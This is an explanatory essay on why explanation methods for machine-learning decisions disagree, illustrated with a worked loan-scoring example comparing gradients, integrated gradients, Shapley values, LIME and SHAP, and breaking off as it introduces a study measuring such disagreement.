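# Why there is no agreed explanation of a machine-learning decision, and what this means for the people who must judge one

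## What people ask of an explanation of an automated decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to show people how a computer model arrived at its output. In machine learning, engineers supply past cases with known outcomes instead of writing a rule by hand, and a training procedure fits the rule to those cases. A bank might supply its records of old loans, including whether each borrower repaid. The trained model takes in pieces of information about a case, called features, such as income or number of missed payments, and returns a score that the bank uses to approve or refuse the loan. Employment agencies, hospitals and criminal courts have used similar models. Explanations are needed because the rule often combines so many features in such complicated ways that nobody can follow it by reading it, including the people who trained the model.

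Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan because of such a score, and she asks why. She is the affected person, the one the decision is about. The bank is the decision-maker, the organisation that uses the model and supplies the explanation. She may want to know which facts about her counted, what would have got her the loan, what rule the bank followed, or whether the refusal was a mistake. An answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered, and computer scientists have built separate explanation methods (procedures that produce an explanation from a model and a case) for most of them.

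### Five kinds of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), by Vera Liao and Kush Varshney, describes a collection of more than 50 questions that users ask, which Liao and her collaborators gathered by interviewing 20 designers about 16 machine-learning applications. They sorted the questions into nine categories and later paired them with methods that could answer them.

The usual answer to "which facts counted?" is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in one decision. Sorting the features by these numbers produces a list of the most important ones, such as missed payments, then income, then years in the job. The two best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the case, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players.

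A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a loan that the bank would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. An algorithm typically finds such a statement by searching for an altered application that reverses the result and is as close as possible to the real one, using a measure of closeness that somebody has to choose.

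An attribution and a counterfactual can list different features for the same refusal and both be correct. Missed payments may have lowered the applicant's score the most, even though a modest raise would have put her above the bank's threshold. The attribution then ranks missed payments first, while the counterfactual includes only income.

If she wants the rule itself, she needs an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read and follow. One example is a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments, a sum she could redo herself. An attribution or counterfactual for a model that people cannot read directly is a post hoc explanation, meaning that someone computes it after the fact. Most post hoc methods approximate in some way, and Liao and Varshney acknowledge a long dispute over whether anyone should rely on them when a readable model is available.

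Explanation by similar cases works more like precedent. The method searches past applications for people who resemble a refused loan applicant and shows how the model treated them. Similar applicants who were also refused are used to justify the decision, and one who differed slightly and got the loan serves as a counterfactual. The explanation again depends on a choice of what counts as similar.

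Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's inner workings by identifying which parts of a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units) carry out which step of the computation. An engineer looking for a fault may need this detail, but a borrower who has been refused a loan would probably have little use for it.

The wording of her question matters too. In 2019 Tim Miller, a computer scientist, surveyed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology and stressed that people's explanations are contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of what they expected. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller report hearing the same from designers. One informant worked with a model that predicted clothing sales. When LIME gave "boot cut" as the reason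 a pair of trousers would not sell, she still wondered whether a skinny cut would sell better.

### Whether the decision was right

None of the five kinds was made for the applicant who thinks the bank got it wrong. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts a distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons for accepting it. Huang and Grote further separate justification from recourse and contestability. Justification in their sense concerns the use of the model on everybody, and experts have to supply it through testing and audits. Recourse concerns what the applicant could do to get a different answer next time. For contestability, she needs information good enough to demand that the bank revoke this decision.

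Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define a wrong decision precisely. The bank wants to know whether the applicant would repay, but it cannot observe that in advance. The next best thing is p(x), the true probability of repayment for someone with her features. The bank might decide to lend whenever p(x) exceeds some threshold, but it does not know p(x) either. It has only a model's estimate of p, applied to whatever its files record about her. The refusal can therefore be wrong because she would in fact have repaid. It can also be wrong by the bank's own standard, if her true features put her above the threshold but a bad estimate or a false entry in the file put her below it.

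A feature attribution can describe the estimate perfectly and still leave her unable to judge whether the estimate was good, because it doesn't compare the estimate with p(x) or with what she would have done.

Lay people ask whether it is right to use a system when they get the chance. In *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues showed 24 people in Austria, among them job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and care workers, one of two systems and let them question the examiner for half an hour. One system was an algorithm that the Austrian employment service had commissioned to score job-seekers' chances but never put into live use, and the other was a wristband that detects falls. Participants asked 31 questions about which features the system considered and why, 28 of them about the employment algorithm, and most came before the researchers had handed out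 a list of suggested questions. Feature attribution therefore answers something people want to know. Participants also asked 18 times about the intention behind the system and nine times whether it was right to deploy it, and some wanted to know how a mistake could be corrected or whether there was a right of appeal. They were voting on whether to adopt a system, and people who have just had a refusal might well ask in different proportions.

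### Who has to understand it

People without training in machine learning use explanations for different purposes. An applicant who has been refused must decide whether to accept the decision, change something and reapply, or dispute it. To dispute it, she must be able to spot a false entry or a fact that should not have counted. Some applicants are better placed to use an explanation than others. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports a workshop discussion of software that screens rental applications. Participants expected brokers and well-informed applicants to learn from the explanations and adjust, while applicants who were already at a disadvantage would keep being rejected.

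A caseworker has to decide whether to follow the model or overrule it. Under the Austrian scheme, counsellors could change the group the algorithm chose for a job-seeker if they gave a reason, so they needed to know enough about the grounds for that choice to dispute it. A participant in the workshop said that officials who check farmers' compliance grow sceptical of the model as a whole when they cannot override a prediction.

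A judge has to determine whether the decision was lawful and who is responsible for it. There is a little evidence on how legally trained readers view explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision and collected nine usable questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The sample was very small and hand-picked, but people who work on law and AI should, if anything, have found the explanations easier to understand than most judges would.

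Patients usually make treatment decisions with a doctor, and many would rather have the doctor explain how AI was used. In the survey for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 31 respondents (73.8%) said it was important for a provider to explain how an AI result led to a decision. The patients interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* disagreed about whether they needed to understand AI decisions themselves, and some were content to trust physicians and regulators.

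### Three levels of disagreement

Explanations serve many purposes, so researchers unsurprisingly disagree about them. It helps to separate the several questions on which they disagree.

People disagree even about what an explanation is. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained in 2016 that writers on interpretability rarely said what they meant by it, and Bhatt and colleagues cite him for the view that "explainability" is ill-defined. At their own workshop, they asked 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers from five countries to agree, in small groups, on a definition. One proposal was a summary that lets people verify that a model serves its purpose. Another was whatever brings a person's mental picture of the model closer to its behaviour, and a third was anything that lets a human and a model decide better together than either alone. A method could easily satisfy one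 of these definitions and fail another. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, give the example of a self-driving car that steers into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to hear that the car was saving a life, and a court wants to know who should pay for the damage.

Two people can want the same kind of explanation and still disagree about what it should show. Both may want a feature attribution, for example, but differ over what "most important" means. Attribution methods calculate their numbers differently, and State and colleagues observe that the exact meaning of the number varies with the calculation. If two methods applied to the same model and case differ in the top features, their order or their direction, each may still have calculated its own quantity correctly.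 The goal of a counterfactual explanation is easier to state: find the smallest change that reverses the decision. But *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that methods define a minimal change differently. A large change to one feature or small changes to three could each count as the smallest, depending on the definition.

Researchers also disagree over how to check an explanation. They most often test its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model does, but they measure this in several incompatible ways. People also want other things from an explanation. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists more than ten criteria from earlier work and notes that some conflict. A compact explanation leaves things out, so it may be incomplete. A stable explanation stays the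 same for similar cases, which is a fault if the model treats those cases differently. An engineer looking for a bug may insist on faithfulness, while a lay user may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter.

The levels depend on one another. If nobody has specified what quantity a list of features should report, no test can show that one list is right and another wrong.

### How much the field has settled

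Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tried to measure how much effort goes into such questions. They collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. The text gives the papers' dates as 2023 and 2024, but the detailed breakdown also includes one conference from 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what explaining was supposed to achieve, and 11% included a study with human users.

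The researchers checked the language model on only 25 randomly chosen paper-and-question pairs, which they answered by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of agreement anywhere between about 70% and 96%. The finding that most papers propose methods would hold despite errors on this scale. The two figures of 11% are less reliable, because an error rate of 12%, if the errors fell evenly across the questions, would be as large as the figures themselves.

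The way papers were selected also affects the results. The search began with words such as "explainable" and "interpretability" in abstracts, and Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, remarks that a paper belongs to the field simply by saying so. The main count also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. A smaller check of 2025 papers from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference found user studies in about a fifth of them and formal definitions in almost none.

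The same team surveyed people who work with explanations. Of 43 respondents, they set aside nine who used only interpretable models, which left 34, about 71% of them in academia. Feature attribution was the most popular kind of explanation, with 24 mentions spread over 16 techniques. Just over half of the respondents had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. Asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users. Three-quarters nevertheless said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners in earlier research praised explanations they had misread. One could add that only ten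 of the 34 were writing for non-experts, so the survey is better evidence about the people who make explanations than about the people refused by an automated decision.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods, and they answer three objections. The first is that existing methods are too flawed to deserve foundations. They reply that they want clear goals for future methods, which does not require theorems about the old ones. The second is that quick empirical work helps practitioners sooner, to which they answer that it also wastes effort on dead ends. The third, and the hardest to dismiss, is that deep learning did well with methods that worked years before there was any theory of them. They reply that people could tell good deep learning methods from bad without understanding either, because they could measure whether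 predictions became more accurate, and that explanation methods have no comparable measure.

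## One refused loan explained in six ways

Feature attributions can disagree even about a model small enough to work through on paper. Suppose a bank calculates a loan applicant's risk from three features: the number of payments she has missed (m), her debt in years of income (d) and the share of her credit limit that she is using (u). The formula is

risk score = m² · d + 3u

and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 5. The applicant has missed two payments, owes a year's income and has used up her credit limit. With m = 2, d = 1 and u = 1 she scores 2² × 1 + 3 × 1 = 7, and the bank turns her down.

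The model is imaginary and far simpler than a real one, but like most real models it contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A missed payment adds more to the score of someone deep in debt, and debt adds nothing to the score of someone who has never missed a payment. Credit use adds three times its value to the score, whatever the other features are.

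### Slopes and removals

The gradient measures how steeply the score would rise if one feature increased very slightly and the others stayed the same. Calculus gives a slope of 2md for missed payments, which is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for this applicant. The slope for debt is m², also 4, and the slope for credit use is 3, so the gradient is (4, 4, 3).

A slope depends on the units. If the bank recorded debt in months of income, the applicant's debt would be 12, and the formula would have to divide it by 12 to produce the same scores. The slope for debt would then be 4/12, or 0.33. Debt would fall from joint first place to last, although every applicant's score would be unchanged.

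Gradient times input removes this problem by multiplying each slope by the applicant's value. That gives 4 × 2 = 8 for missed payments, 4 × 1 = 4 for debt and 3 × 1 = 3 for credit use, or (8, 4, 3). Measuring debt in months gives the same answer, since 0.33 × 12 is again 4. But the three numbers add up to 15, more than twice the score they are supposed to explain. The calculation applies the slope at the applicant's position all the way down to zero, although the curve m² is much flatter near zero than at 2.

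Another method removes each feature in turn by setting it to zero and measures how far the score falls. Removing either missed payments or debt lowers the score by 4, from 7 to 3, and removing credit use lowers it by 3, from 7 to 4. Removal therefore gives (4, 4, 3), which matches the gradient only by coincidence. If she had missed three payments, the gradient would be (6, 9, 3) and removal would give (9, 9, 3). The removal figures for the actual applicant add up to 11 instead of 7 because removing either missed payments or debt removes the whole product of the two, so those 4 points are counted twice.

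### Dividing up the score

Two other methods produce numbers that add up correctly. They compare the applicant with a baseline, which is a reference case or group, and divide the difference between the two scores among the features. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only once somebody has specified what the input should have been instead. The first baseline considered here is zero, meaning no missed payments, no debt and no credit in use. It scores 0 and the applicant scores 7, so there are 7 points to divide.

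Integrated gradients moves the applicant from the baseline to her real position in a straight line, with all the features changing in step, and adds up the slopes along the way. For a model f, an applicant x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

where α is the fraction of the journey completed. At fraction α she has 2α missed payments and a debt of α, so the slope for missed payments is 2 × 2α × α = 4α². Its average over the whole journey is 4/3. Missed payments rise by 2 in all, which gives 2 × 4/3 = 2.67. The slope for debt is (2α)² = 4α², again with an average of 4/3, but debt rises only by 1, so it gets 1.33. Credit use has a slope of 3 throughout and gets 3. The result is (2.67, 1.33, 3), which adds up to 7.

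Shapley values come from a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among players. The players join one at a time, each receives the amount by which the total changes on joining, and the final share is the average over every possible order of joining. If v(S) is the total that a set S of players achieves, then the share of player i among n players is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

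where the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out, and the first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

When the players are features, a feature joins by switching from the baseline's value to the applicant's. Credit use adds 3 points whenever it joins. The product of missed payments and debt stays at zero until both have joined, so whichever joins later adds all 4 of its points. Each joins later than the other in three of the six possible orders, so each adds 2 points on average. The Shapley values for missed payments, debt and credit use are therefore (2, 2, 3).

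We can instead compare her with an average applicant, who has one missed payment, a debt of one year's income and half the credit limit in use. That person scores 1² × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, which leaves 4.5 points to divide. Raising missed payments from 1 to 2 increases the first term from 1 to 4, adding 3 points in any order. Debt is the same for both people and adds nothing, while credit use adds 1.5, so the Shapley values are now (3, 0, 1.5).

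| Method | Missed payments | Debt | Credit use | Total | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | missed payments and debt tie, then credit use |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 | missed payments, debt, credit use |
| Removing one feature (set to zero) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | missed payments and debt tie, then credit use |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.67 | 1.33 | 3 | 7 | credit use, missed payments, debt |
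| Shapley values from zero | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | credit use, then missed payments and debt tie |
| Shapley values against the average applicant | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | missed payments, credit use, debt counts for nothing |

Credit use ranks first, second or last, depending on the explanation. Debt ties for first in one and gets zero in another. Every figure is exact and the whole model fits on one line, so the disagreement doesn't come from faulty arithmetic, too little data or secrecy. Explanations of larger models also disagree, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often.

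The numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Some measure the effect of a tiny change from the applicant's current position, some the effect of removing a whole feature, and some the difference between two cases. These need not match, just as a car's speed need not match the distance it has travelled, but software for explaining models shows them all as bar charts of "importance".

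### How to share a product

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both start from zero and divide 7 points, but they divide them differently. The product m²d contributes 4 points that neither feature could contribute alone, and arithmetic doesn't determine how to split them between the two.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of treating an interaction between features. A pure effect counts only what a feature contributes alone, a partial effect adds a share of the interaction, and a full effect counts everything that would disappear without the feature. From a zero baseline, missed payments and debt each have a pure effect of 0, a partial effect of 2 (the Shapley value) and a full effect of 4 (the removal figure). Credit use doesn't interact with anything, so it gets 3 on every count. It ranks first by pure effect but last by full effect because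 the figures for the other two features change.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticizes this even split. It proves that when a model multiplies independent features whose averages are zero, Shapley values give each feature an equal share of the output, whatever the feature's value. The same happens with the loan when the baseline is zero. If an applicant had four missed payments and a debt of one year's income, the product would be 16, and the Shapley values would still give half of it to debt.

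Integrated gradients gives missed payments twice as much as debt, because m is squared in the formula. Mathematics does not settle whether this division is fairer, though it may look so. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline are each the only method to satisfy a certain list of five reasonable conditions, leaving aside some technicalities. The two lists share four conditions, one of which is that a feature the model never uses gets zero, and differ in the fifth. For Shapley values, the fifth condition is that if the score never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not reduce its attribution. For integrated gradients, it is that if the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the features'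 values. For example, when the score is (x₁ + x₂)³ and the features are 5 and 1, integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, exactly 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the first division a bit more principled, though they add that Shapley values are not required to move smoothly between the two cases. Anyone who wants to prove that one method is right must first decide which fifth condition matters more.

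Removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree when no interaction affects the comparison. Against the average applicant, all three give (3, 0, 1.5), because the two applicants have the same debt and differ only in missed payments and credit use. Herbinger and colleagues use this to reduce disagreement by dividing cases into groups within which interactions are weak.

### Compared with whom?

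The explanations that agree on (3, 0, 1.5) give debt a zero only because she owes as much as the average applicant. Debt still affects her score. At two missed payments, every tenth of a year's income that she repaid would lower it by 0.4. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows more generally that, for some models and cases, a feature relevant to the prediction has a Shapley value of exactly zero while an irrelevant one has a value above zero.

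The meaning of a zero baseline depends on how the bank records its data, although zero looks more neutral than an average. Suppose the bank's file contained the unused share of the credit limit instead of the used share. The applicant has nothing unused, so her value would be 0, the same as the baseline. Gradient times input, removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values from zero would all give credit use no importance instead of ranking it first, although every person's score would stay the same. To keep the old result, somebody would have to change the baseline for the unused share to 1.

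An average can also be the wrong comparison. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes a loan applicant named Ruth, built from a German credit dataset, whose predicted chance of success was 0.73. That was just below the level the hypothetical bank required, but above the dataset's average of 0.70. Shapley values calculated against everybody in the data would therefore add up to a positive number and explain why Ruth did slightly better than average, when she wants to know why she was not approved. The paper instead compares her with the top quarter of applicants, whose predicted chance was at least 0.76. Some credit lenders' reasons follow a similar idea. The calculation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) replaces missing information with the values of a reference applicant who passes.

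Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing the baseline to suit the person who will use the explanation. A refused applicant can't become younger, so the baseline would have her own age, and the whole difference would be attributed to features she can change. This would make the list more useful for planning, but it couldn't show whether the bank had held her age against her, because age would get zero however heavily the model relied on it.

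When no single person is an obvious comparison, one can average the Shapley values over a group of baselines. This comparison is harder to picture, and Kumar and colleagues note that there may be no actual case with the average output, so nobody familiar with the situation would have expected it. The result also depends on the scale used for averaging. Many credit models work internally in log-odds, a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0 and 100%. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* considers log-odds of 0 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 50% and about 98%. Averaging the probabilities gives 74%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 88%. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average, so the choice of scale changes their total.

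### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

LIME does not require an explicit baseline, but it does require a neighbourhood of cases similar to the applicant's. In the original design (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*), the program generates many altered versions of the applicant, runs each through the bank's model and records the scores. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the features to those scores, counting the versions that resemble her more heavily. The weights on the features are the explanation.

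The outcome is easiest to calculate for a simplified version, which Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. This version adds random noise from a bell curve to every feature and fits a straight-line formula to the results. They proved that with enough samples the fitted weights equal the average gradient over the neighbourhood. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, which is the same for each feature. The slope for missed payments, 2md, averages 4, because m and d vary independently around 2 and 1. The slope for debt, m², averages 4 + s², because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. The slope for credit use stays at 3. The explanation is therefore (4, 4 + s², 3).

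Setting s = 1 gives (4, 5, 3), so debt now leads the list alone. Setting s = 0.1 gives (4, 4.01, 3), and as s shrinks towards zero the result approaches the gradient. This happens because a smooth curved surface is almost flat over a small enough patch, so the plane that fits the patch best has nearly the same slope as the surface at that point.

The LIME software that people install behaves differently. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes its default settings for tables of numerical data. The software divides each feature's range into four brackets, each containing a quarter of the reference data. It invents 5,000 people by picking a bracket at random for each feature, independently of the others, and then a value inside that bracket. For each feature, it records only whether the invented person falls in the same bracket as the applicant, and it counts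 people less if they differ from her in more brackets. The final weights therefore apply to statements such as "missed payments are between 1 and 3", and shrinking the neighbourhood does not turn them into slopes.

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what the weights become when there are many samples. If resemblance hardly affects the weighting, a feature's weight is 4/3 times the difference between two averages: the average score of invented people in the applicant's bracket, and the average score of all of them. This is closer to a comparison with a population than to a slope. Two applicants in the same brackets therefore get the same explanation apart from random variation, while one who crosses a boundary by a few euros may get a completely different one. For some settings of the bandwidth, the number that controls how quickly the weighting falls off, a feature's weight can cancel to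 zero. But when the bank's model is itself a weighted sum, LIME's weights are proportional to the true ones, and features the model ignores get zero apart from sampling noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier study of a simplified version, found that the weights were roughly proportional to the gradient. It advised against reading much into their exact size because the bandwidth affected them so much.

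### SHAP and features that go together

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of procedures for estimating Shapley values. Estimates are necessary because the exact calculation requires the model's output for every possible set of known features. There are 8 such sets for three features and more than a million for 20. KernelSHAP samples some of the sets and fits a weighted sum to them, much as LIME does, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of models built from decision trees.

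Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people and averages the resulting scores. Someone has to choose which people to use. If the values come from the whole population, SHAP ignores the correlations between features and can combine the applicant's income with the postcode of someone who earns much more or less. Using only people who share the applicant's known features preserves the correlations.

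An example adapted from Janzing and colleagues shows the consequences. Suppose a bank scores people on income alone, with 2 points of risk for a low income and 0 for a high one. Half the applicants have low incomes, so the average score is 1. The file also contains postcode, which matches income exactly because everyone with a low income lives in one district and everyone else lives in another. An applicant with a low income scores 2, so the explanation must account for the 1 point above average.

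When the calculation breaks the correlation, it still draws incomes from the whole town after her postcode is known, so the expected score doesn't change. Income gets the whole point and postcode gets none, or (1, 0). When the calculation keeps the correlation, knowing her postcode reveals her income and raises the expected score from 1 to 2. Whichever feature comes first in the order gets the point and the other gets nothing. Averaging over both orders gives (½, ½), so postcode receives half the blame even though the model doesn't use it.

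The software's name may not identify which calculation it performed. Kumar and colleagues compared what each method in the family is meant to compute with what its algorithm actually computes. KernelSHAP is meant to preserve correlations between features, but it breaks them by treating the features as independent to reduce computation. TreeSHAP has one version that preserves correlations and another that breaks them.

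Janzing and colleagues argue for breaking correlations. A computer program's inputs cause its output, they say, so we should measure an input's influence by changing it and leaving the others alone, however income and postcode are related in the real world. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that keeping correlations could lead someone checking a model for discrimination to conclude wrongly that it used a forbidden feature. In their example, a simple model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten features, but all seven received some importance when the calculation kept correlations.

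Breaking correlations has its own drawback because it creates people who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model in which one feature is the product of two others. Changing that feature separately gives combinations that the training data never contained, so the model's outputs for them are unreliable, and the explanation is calculated partly from those outputs. There is also a case for attributing part of the refusal to postcode. In redlining, lenders refused to serve certain neighbourhoods, and location served as a proxy for race. An auditor looking for that kind of substitution would want a method that detects when one feature carries information about another.

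Keeping correlations also causes practical problems. If no one else in the data shares any of the applicant's exact values, the first feature in any order identifies her, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets an equal share. Income recorded to the cent could easily have this effect. Treating similar values as equal can avoid this, but someone must then decide how similar they have to be. Duplicate information also changes the shares. Kumar and colleagues derive a formula for this effect, which can be applied to the loan with a baseline of zero. If debt appears twice, in years and in months, and either entry is enough to reveal it, the share for missed payments rises from 2 to 2.67. Each debt entry gets 0.67, so debt's total falls from 2 to 1.33.

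*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which both of SHAP's inventors co-wrote, concludes that the right choice depends on the purpose. Breaking correlations is true to the model, which suits an applicant who wants to know how the bank's program treated her. A scientist who cares more about the world than about any one model is better served by keeping them, which is true to the data. Chen and colleagues tested the second claim on gene measurements from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A ranking that kept correlations found more of the 40. The division is sensible, but it doesn't settle every case. An applicant who suspects that the bank has used her income as a stand-in for where she lives has reason to want both kinds of explanation.

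### Simple formulas for different surroundings

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It traces the differences between methods to five choices. Four have already appeared in the loan example: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to take from the baseline to the applicant, and which altered cases count as nearby. The fifth is which rule to use for dividing a quantity at each step when a method passes it backwards through the layers of a neural network.

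Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, go further and describe eight methods as versions of a single procedure. Each replaces the complicated model with a simple weighted sum that approximates it as closely as possible for a set of cases around the applicant. The methods differ in which cases they include and in how they measure how closely the sum matches the model. The gradient method uses cases in a vanishingly small region around her. Integrated gradients uses cases along the line from zero to her actual values, while gradient times input uses only those at the end of that line nearest to her. LIME and KernelSHAP use copies of her data with some features switched off, and weight the copies differently.

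The loan shows why no imitation works everywhere. The gradient is almost perfect for very small changes but less accurate for larger ones. It predicts that one fewer missed payment would lower her score by 4, to 3, when the true score would be 1 + 3 = 4. For no missed payments, it predicts −1, when the true score would be 3. The Shapley values from zero correctly predict that setting both missed payments and debt to zero would leave 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 points. For setting missed payments alone to zero, they predict 5, which is 2 too high, and they can't be used to predict the effect of repaying a tenth of her debt.

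Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. If a simple explanation imitates the model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the gap between the model and the simple formula that best fits it. If the model is a weighted sum, the gap is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. If the model contains a product such as m²d, the gap is positive, and it is futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. However, the theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and it might be one that no applicant would care about.

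They also ran an experiment in which a neural network predicted life expectancy from national statistics. For 100 cases, they changed the features that each method had ranked lowest, which should barely affect the prediction if those features are unimportant. Which method did best depended largely on how they changed the features. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, removal, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added small random noise instead, the gradient and a version of it averaged over nearby points did best. They report similar results for data on home-equity loans.

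Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for choosing a method, which is that if the model is a weighted sum, the explanation should recover its weights. For continuous features, the gradient meets this requirement and integrated gradients, in its usual form, does not. If an applicant uses none of her credit, the gradient still gives credit use a 3, because that is its weight in the formula, while integrated gradients from zero gives it a zero, because it added nothing to her score. Someone trying to reconstruct the bank's formula needs the 3, but the applicant asking what counted against her might well prefer the zero, so the requirement settles the choice only for someone who already wants the formula. Han and colleagues also point out that none of the eight methods properly suits features that come in whole numbers. The number of missed payments is one such feature, and its gradient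 describes what would happen if the applicant had missed a tiny fraction of one more payment.

### What the applicant would do with each list

A refused applicant who gets only one of the six lists will probably start at the top. With gradient times input, she would worry most about her missed payments. These are hard to undo, so she might wait for them to drop off her record. With the gradient or the removal figures, she would also turn to her debt, and she would have the least reason to pay down her credit card. With integrated gradients or Shapley values from zero, she would pay off the card first. If the bank compared her with the average applicant, she would work on her payment record and then the card. She would have no reason to repay any of the loan debt, even though repaying it would lower her score. But a large enough change in any one of the three features would get her the loan.

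If she suspected a mistake, she would also check different parts of her file depending on which list she had. Suppose the bank had recorded one missed payment too many, an error that would account for 3 of her 7 points. She would probably check her missed payments if they were at the top of the list, but if credit use was at the top, she would check her card statements and find nothing wrong.

Attributions were not designed to recommend actions, and Kumar and colleagues give an example of how they can mislead. Suppose a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where higher is better, and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and the average score is 0, so x gets a Shapley value of 2. Seeing a large positive value for a feature on which she is already above average, she might try to raise x further, but any change to it would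 lower her score.

Chen and colleagues tested whether rankings could help people who want a loan. They trained a simple model on records from LendingClub, an online lending platform, to predict who would default. Then they ranked each hypothetical applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, starting with the highest-ranked, to the average for all borrowers. Predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the calculation that breaks correlations. This is good evidence that applicants waste effort if they are told to change features the model doesn't use, but weaker evidence that the more effective ranking is good advice. In a model of this kind, the Shapley value that breaks correlations is exactly the change in the model's internal score from setting a feature to its average, so the test favored a ranking based on the same change the experimenters made. Real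 applicants can't set their age or their past to the average, and the features they can change may take very different amounts of money and time.

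## A study that measured how often explanation methods disagree

A made-up loan formula can show that attributions may disagree, but not how often they do with models trained on real data. Krishna and colleagues measured that, and studied what people who work with explanations do when attributions disagree. Their paper first appeared in 2022. The final version, which differs in some of its figures, appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

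The researchers began by interviewing 25 data scientists for half an hour each at three American companies in technology and finance. All of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreeing. These rates may be higher than among data scientists in general, because the researchers recruited participants through the companies' own groups for explainable machine learning.

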